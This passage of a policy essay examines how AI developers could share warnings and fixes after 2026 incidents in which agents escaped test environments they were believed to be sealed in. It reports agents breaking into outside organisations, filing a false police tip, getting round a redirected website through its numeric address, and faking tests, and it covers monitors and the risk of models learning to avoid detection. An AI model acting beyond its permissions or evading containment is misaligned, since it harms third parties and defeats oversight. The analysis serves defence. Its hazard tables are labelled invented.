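Developers also cannot count on the Act staying in force. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension runs only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the House had voted to renew it through 2035 in the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's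 homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

A safe harbour written for AI could last longer and cover more kinds of failure. The American law on patient safety organisations is a useful model because it protects the hospital's confidential analysis but not the medical record, which an injured patient can still use in court. An AI law could protect what a developer tells a common body about the causes of an incident and leave the agent's logs available as evidence. Injured people would lose little if developers had to keep the logs. Without that duty, the only good account of what happened could be the protected analysis, which injured people could not use in court.

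### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that gives one to a rival without a confidentiality agreement may lose legal protection for it.

Fixes differ greatly in how much they reveal about how a company trains its models. Advice to block all outgoing connections from a test network reveals almost nothing. Inoculation prompting reveals more, because a rival would need details of the training to use it. Researchers have still published results for it on an Anthropic model, so companies do not always put secrecy first. They are probably less willing to publish training data or details of a method that gives them a commercial lead.

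Some fixes give that kind of lead. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on people's judgements of its answers to make it more truthful, less harmful and better at doing what users asked. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. A company could reasonably want to keep such a method to itself. Sharing it would also have mixed effects on safety, because every developer that adopted it would get a more capable product as well as a better-behaved one. A fix for reward hacking would raise the same difficulty, because customers will pay more for a coding agent that does not fake its tests.

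A detailed description of a flaw can also help attackers. Attacks often work on more than one model, so a company that publishes a jailbreak may expose its rivals' users as well as its own. Delaying publication until a fix is ready, as software companies do, suits models that a developer runs on its own computers. It works much less well for downloaded models, because the developer cannot recall old copies and many owners will never replace them.

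*Tiered access* gives different groups different amounts of detail. The public might learn that agents have been escaping through a certain kind of network gap. Every developer might receive the setting that closes it, but only a few security teams would receive the full record of the escapes. Somebody has to decide who gets the full record, and a small developer who doesn't get it may be the one that most needs help. Each additional person who receives it also makes a leak more likely.

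A company can sometimes share a fix without the exploit, for example by handing over a filter but not the jailbreaks used to build it. A skilled attacker may still work out the flaw from the filter. The recipient also needs to test the filter, and the jailbreaks are the obvious test. A trusted third party could solve this by holding the jailbreaks, trying them on each developer's model and reporting only the scores. This is the most promising arrangement for jailbreaks because no developer would have to show a rival its attacks or training methods. It would help little with sharing training fixes, because a rival cannot use one without the details that make it sensitive.

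### Waiting for someone else to go first

In the earlier example of six companies, developing a fix took 100 working days and adapting someone else's took 30, so each company would rather wait for another to develop one. This is the *free-rider problem*, and if all six wait, nobody gets a fix.

Suppose that leaving the hazard in place would cost each company the equivalent of *L* working days, and that each must decide once, without knowing what the others will do. A company that waits then spends 30 days if somebody else develops the fix and loses *L* if nobody does. Let *q* be the probability that none of the others develops it. If every company follows the same strategy, sometimes developing and sometimes waiting, the two choices must cost the same on average:

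100 = 30(1 − *q*) + *Lq*, so *q* = 70 / (*L* − 30).

If *L* is 310 days, *q* is 0.25. With two companies, each has a 25 per cent chance of waiting, and the chance that both wait is about 6 per cent. With six, each has about a 76 per cent chance of waiting, because 0.76⁵ is roughly 0.25, and the chance that all six wait rises to about 19 per cent. If the companies could not share, each would develop its own fix, since 100 days is less than 310, so the prospect of borrowing a fix can leave them all without one.

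Real companies can avoid this trap because they can talk to each other and divide the work, or pay a common body to do it, as nuclear operators pay INPO. A company that has had an incident also usually has to repair its own system anyway. OpenAI needed better isolation after July regardless of what its rivals did, and once it had made the repair, describing it to others would have had little downside apart from the legal risk. Free-riding is therefore a weak reason to expect companies to withhold fixes they already have, but a stronger reason to expect too little research on hazards that have not yet hurt any of them.

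An exchange could also admit only companies that contribute. But a company it excluded would still have the hazard, and some of the people harmed would be outsiders who had no say in the matter.

### Rules that keep small developers out

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for AI "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with the companies he criticised, but one of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also warned that some industries have set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Some lawmakers worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

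American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, did something of this kind in 1980. A widely used electrical code was about to allow plastic conduit, which they said could give off toxic fumes in a fire. They arranged for about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court rejected their claim to immunity from antitrust law. The fumes may have been a real hazard, but the manufacturers had won by recruiting voters without proving that the hazard existed.

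Common rules carry more of this danger than shared fixes do. In the six-company illustration, borrowing a fix saves 70 days, which are worth more to a small company than to a large one. A rule that requires 60 days of proof from every company burdens small companies more, because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. The companies that promised common standards in the White House Accord are all large, so none of them will bear that heavier burden.

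Small developers can also lose by being outside an exchange. The Frontier Model Forum shares warnings only among its members, so a start-up outside it may be the last to hear of a weakness that its own agents have. Letting such companies receive warnings and fixes on equal terms would answer part of Gomez's objection. It would also help if any common rule stated the result a developer must achieve, such as keeping agents inside the test network, instead of naming a product or method. Under such a rule, the makers of plastic conduit could have won approval by passing a test for fumes.

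## Which of these mechanisms could AI developers adopt?

US law allows AI developers to exchange most warnings and fixes, so the remaining obstacles are mostly practical. Sharing worked in aviation and nuclear power under particular conditions, and AI developers could copy a mechanism exactly and still gain little if those conditions are missing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, defends the comparison against some critics who think the two differ too much for it to be useful at all. It argues that discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself an important lesson.

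### The conditions that made sharing work

Frontier AI meets only some of the seven conditions that helped sharing work in other industries. They are similar equipment, a known list of affected systems, one party responsible for the design, slow change, visible accidents, a shared reputational risk, and someone who checks whether organisations adopt the mitigations.

One A320 fix suited thousands of aircraft because they ran the same software. AI developers each have their own models, but these often fail in similar ways. A researcher who finds a flaw might therefore want to warn a dozen organisations, and could spend a day or more filling in their forms, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. AI systems are similar enough for developers to share warnings, tests and network settings. Training fixes are much less suitable for sharing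 because each developer has to run them again on its own model.

The FAA knew from registers who owned each A320, and Airbus worked out which configurations were suspect. A list of frontier developers would be far shorter than a list of airlines, but a warning about unsafe tests must also reach the outside firms that run them, and no public register lists those firms. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents. The workshop's report stresses the need for detailed records of deployed models, agents and suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A developer with such records could find the affected tests quickly.

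Unlike with a model, it is unclear who is responsible for the design of a test. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because the company and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in an offline simulation.

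AI clearly does not meet the condition of slow change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. The same rule would suit shared fixes, although a network setting is likely to stay valid for longer than a measurement of a model's behaviour.

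AI accidents are also much harder to detect than plane crashes. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false police tip, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, according to TechRadar. Google confirmed Gemini's May breach after roughly four months. The Mitiga co-founder counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, but thinks the total is probably above 80. He has a commercial interest in the problem, and the totals depend on what counts as one case, but the delays alone show that an exchange would often receive reports months after the incidents.

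AI developers share a reputational risk. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* connects their interest in a common standards body to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 about a month earlier, which showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. That gave every developer a reason to care about its rivals' conduct, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear utilities. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas the utilities mostly served fixed territories and so did not lose customers to one another by admitting a weakness. Every American nuclear operator also joined INPO, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on AI safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

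No outsider routinely checks whether an AI developer has adopted a rival's fix. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit might provide. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. But developers could start checking a single network setting now, because that is far easier than vouching for a whole company.

### Four designs

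The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal closest to NASA's confidential reporting system, but it is more demanding. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an agent that enters another organisation's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. They would also have to report certain near misses. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, and describe their repairs within 90 days. They would have to report an incident even if they had believed the test was a simulation, so the rule would cover Anthropic's breaches.

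SAFE has no safe harbour, so its members would not get a waiver like the one pilots earn by reporting to NASA. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia launched the alliance behind SAFE, so he may not speak for the developers whose agents caused the incidents. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) would instead help independent researchers who find flaws in other people's models. It proposes a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research, and a central body to pass each flaw to the affected companies.

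*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues for a dedicated information-sharing centre, like those in banking and electric power. According to the paper, a few developers hold most of the critical knowledge, and a weakness discovered today may be irrelevant within months, so warnings have to move faster than in other industries. Existing channels were built for ordinary cyberattacks, and the Frontier Model Forum includes only some of the companies. Membership fees could pay for the new centre.

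The paper's experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The ranking is the considered opinion of a small group, although the paper's subtitle describes it as a "field-wide agenda". It came from a workshop of 14 people, held after interviews with senior specialists, and seven more experts judged how hard each idea would be to carry out. Several authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but the conflicts they disclose mainly concern audits, security testing and agent controls, and so bear less on the case for a sharing centre.

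Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that only developers that contribute safety information would receive it. Developers would give governments details of their models and training, but would share only information about risks, incidents and mitigations with rivals. They acknowledge that this line is hard to draw for alignment methods. NIST is already planning a looser arrangement, a community in which organisations would exchange lessons from incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

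*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, supports the case for INPO by calling nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The closest AI plan to INPO is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body with a mostly independent board that would test models up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly still deciding whether the Standards Authority should assess models itself.

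Hassabis argues that the industry should provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power (quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*). Six companies sharing a budget the size of INPO's in 2007 would pay about $14 million each. The more serious weakness is that pre-release testing examines only the finished product. A body modelled on INPO would have to inspect the places where developers train and test their agents, because most of the 2026 escapes began there.

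On binding orders, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already argued that self-regulation would probably be insufficient, and listed powers to detect and punish non-compliance among the alternatives. Blocking one company's model differs from issuing an airworthiness directive, which orders every company to correct the same hazard. Hoefer reports that the White House task force has told developers to remedy harm quickly, but this applies to the developer that caused the harm.

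An agency also needs to know about a hazard before it can issue orders about it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, but three of the four categories require actual harm. The authorities in those states would therefore never hear about most near misses.

None of the four proposals in the table is operating yet. The last three rows are judgements based largely on how similar arrangements worked in other industries.

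| | Confidential reporting | Information-sharing centre | Peer inspection | Binding directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest AI proposal | SAFE | The centre that Gekker and colleagues suggest | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Amodei's federal agency |
| Members | Developers, users, cloud and tool providers, researchers | Developers, major users, government partners | The largest developers | Every developer the law covers |
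| What they share | Incidents, near misses and agents' records | Threats, incidents and defensive lessons | Inspection findings and good practice | An order to correct a named hazard |
| Protection | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour | Anonymous reports and limited access; a safe harbour needs new law | Private findings | Little, because the regulator can punish |
| Power to compel | Expulsion at most | Loss of access at most | Pressure from peers and perhaps insurers | Fines or a ban on using the model |
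| Main cost | Investigating and analysing each case | Permanent staff and secure systems | Skilled inspectors with access to secrets | An expert regulator, and delay while it decides |
| Likely failure | Companies with the worst cases stay out | Members receive warnings but do not act | The founders go easy on one another | Orders come late or require the wrong fix |

A developer could join several of these mechanisms. An information-sharing centre would be the easiest to start, because the Forum already has an agreement to build on, but it would not by itself check whether members adopted fixes. The centre could borrow from INPO by asking each member to let an outsider verify that it had applied a particular fix. This would require no new law and far less access than a full inspection. The arrangement would fail if a large developer refused, and only a government could then compel that developer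 to comply.

### "No patch to issue"

All four designs assume that there is something to share. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that it would resemble an ordinary software fix. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when an agent uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". The failure lies in the agent's behaviour, which varies from one run to the next. Similarly, ExecutiveGov reports from the NIST workshop that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions.

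Krell supports SAFE and thinks its greatest value will come from near misses, because nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. He also says there is no fix to deploy. Whether he is right depends on the kind of fix, but if he is, an exchange could spread little more than warnings.

A barrier outside the model does not depend on what the agent decides to do. If a test network has no route to the internet, an agent will fail to leave whether it tries in one run out of ten or in every run. Engineers can check the barrier with an ordinary program that tries each exit. Other companies can copy the settings, which makes the barrier very close to a patch. It can still have faults, and under the federal practices published in October, developers should expect agents to find and exploit them frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

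Monitors make mistakes, but engineers can test them without getting the agent to misbehave again. The same federal practices suggest replaying the record of an incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. Another developer could run that record through its own monitor. The replay tests only one way of misbehaving, so a monitor that passes may still miss an agent that misbehaves differently.

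The objection is strongest against fixes that change the model. Training may make a failure rarer without eliminating it, so a developer needs many runs to know whether it has worked. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the British tests, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. If a fix had no effect on that rate, 36 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so a developer could learn fairly quickly that the fix had some effect. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs, and the developer would have to repeat them for the next model. Under the federal practices, a developer that corrects a model after an incident in training should also take care not to make later misbehaviour harder to detect.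 This could happen if the model learned only to avoid being caught.

Krell is therefore right about a model's tendency to misbehave, but wrong about the gaps that let agents escape their test environments. His objection will matter more for agents that customers use, because a developer can cut a test off from the internet, but a customer's agent often needs the internet to do its work. Developers can restrict which actions such an agent may take, but they also have to rely on it to behave well.

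### An illustrative hazard entry and alert

The entry, alert and records below show what an exchange could have sent to developers about tests that were not properly sealed. They are invented, but the causes they describe come from cases in 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent in a test that staff believe is sealed can act on real systems |
| Causes | The developer and its evaluator each assume that the other has cut the connection; a practice website fails and the agent finds the real one; staff redirect a web address to a local copy but leave the site's numeric address open |
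| Possible harm | Break-ins and false reports at organisations that never agreed to take part |
| Applies to | Any supposedly sealed test in which an agent can run code or use a browser, including tests at outside firms |
| Does not cover | Tests that need the live internet, which require a separate entry |
| Risk rating | Each recipient sets its own, because its agents and safeguards differ |
| Valid for | 90 days, or until the network, the evaluator or the model changes |

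The alert is shorter because its readers have to act before studying the details. It leaves out the developer's name and anything that would help an attacker.

> Alert 1, 15 May. An agent reached outside systems from a test that a developer believed was sealed. Check today whether your test machines, or those of your evaluators, can connect to the internet. Pause any test running on a machine that can. Search your records since January for unexpected connections, and warn any organisation that your agents contacted. Apply the fix below and send us the acceptance test result by 12 June.

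The recommended fix, which follows SAFE's draft, is to block every outgoing connection except those on a short approved list. One named person at the developer and one at the evaluator sign the list, so that neither can assume the other has dealt with it. A monitor that the agent cannot alter stops the run if the agent tries to connect to an address that is not on the list. Telling the agent that it is offline does not count as part of the fix, because Anthropic's models had that instruction.

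The acceptance test has four steps.

1. An ordinary program, using the agent's account and tools, tries to reach a harmless outside server that the company owns. It tries the server's name and its numeric address, and every attempt must fail.
2. Staff switch off a practice website and confirm that the agent's browser cannot open the real one.
3. Staff replay the original incident, and the monitor must stop it before the first outside action.
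4. Someone who did not build the test environment repeats the first step without warning.

The exchange then records who has adopted the fix.

| Organisation | Fix in place | Test result | Who checked | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3 June | Passed | An outside auditor | 1 September |
| Developer B | 12 June | Failed at the numeric address on 9 June; passed on 12 June | Developer A | 10 September |
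| Evaluator C, used by A and B | 5 June | Passed | Developer B | 3 September |
| Developer D | No reply | None | Nobody | Not applicable |

If an exchange only sent alerts, its staff would not know that Developer B's first repair had failed or that Developer D had done nothing. The record gives them this information, so they can phone Developer D.

### Which later cases could an alert have reached?

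If Anthropic had noticed its first breach by the end of April, the exchange could have sent its alert on 15 May, and recipients could have applied the fix by 12 June. If the alert had instead gone out on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the breaches, the same four weeks would have ended on 27 August. Given TechRadar's figure of 84 days, the Medicare breach must have happened by early July, because OpenAI had told the Australian government by late September.

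| Later case | When | Alert on 15 May | Alert on 30 July | Would the fix have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini hacks three companies | May | Too late | Too late | Probably |
| First visa forms | May | Too late | Too late | Yes |
| Suspected attempts on Canada's national library | 28 May and 9 June | Too late | Too late | Unknown |
| Medicare breach | By early July | Probably in time | Too late | Unknown |
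| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | In time | Too late | Probably |
| British institute's tests | July | In time | Too late | No, because the testers had allowed internet access |
| False police tip | 18 July | In time | Too late | Only if the model did not need live pages |
| Later visa forms | August | In time | Probably too late | Yes |
| Attempts on Epoch AI's website | October | In time | In time | Partly |

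The May alert would have come in time for six of the nine cases, and the fix would probably have helped in about three: Hugging Face, the later visa forms and Epoch AI. The visa forms were Anthropic's own failure, so preventing it would have required better follow-up within the company rather than sharing. In the other two cases, a warning from one organisation might have protected another. The July alert would have come in time only for Epoch AI.

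The Epoch AI case also shows how hindsight makes this estimate look better than it should. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs redirected its agents to a local copy of Epoch's website. The agents realised that it was a copy, found the real site's numeric address and went back to the real site twice. The acceptance test above tries numeric addresses because of that case, and an alert in May might not have mentioned them. Supervision had also lapsed while a manager was on medical leave, which no network setting would have solved.

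The biggest assumption is that Anthropic could have noticed its first breach in April. If a breach on 30 April had taken 72 days to detect, as the police tip did, Anthropic would have discovered it on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began. Even if the breach had happened on 1 April, Anthropic would not have discovered it until 12 June. If writing the alert and applying the fix had then taken the same six weeks, other developers would have been ready in late July, about two weeks after the attack.
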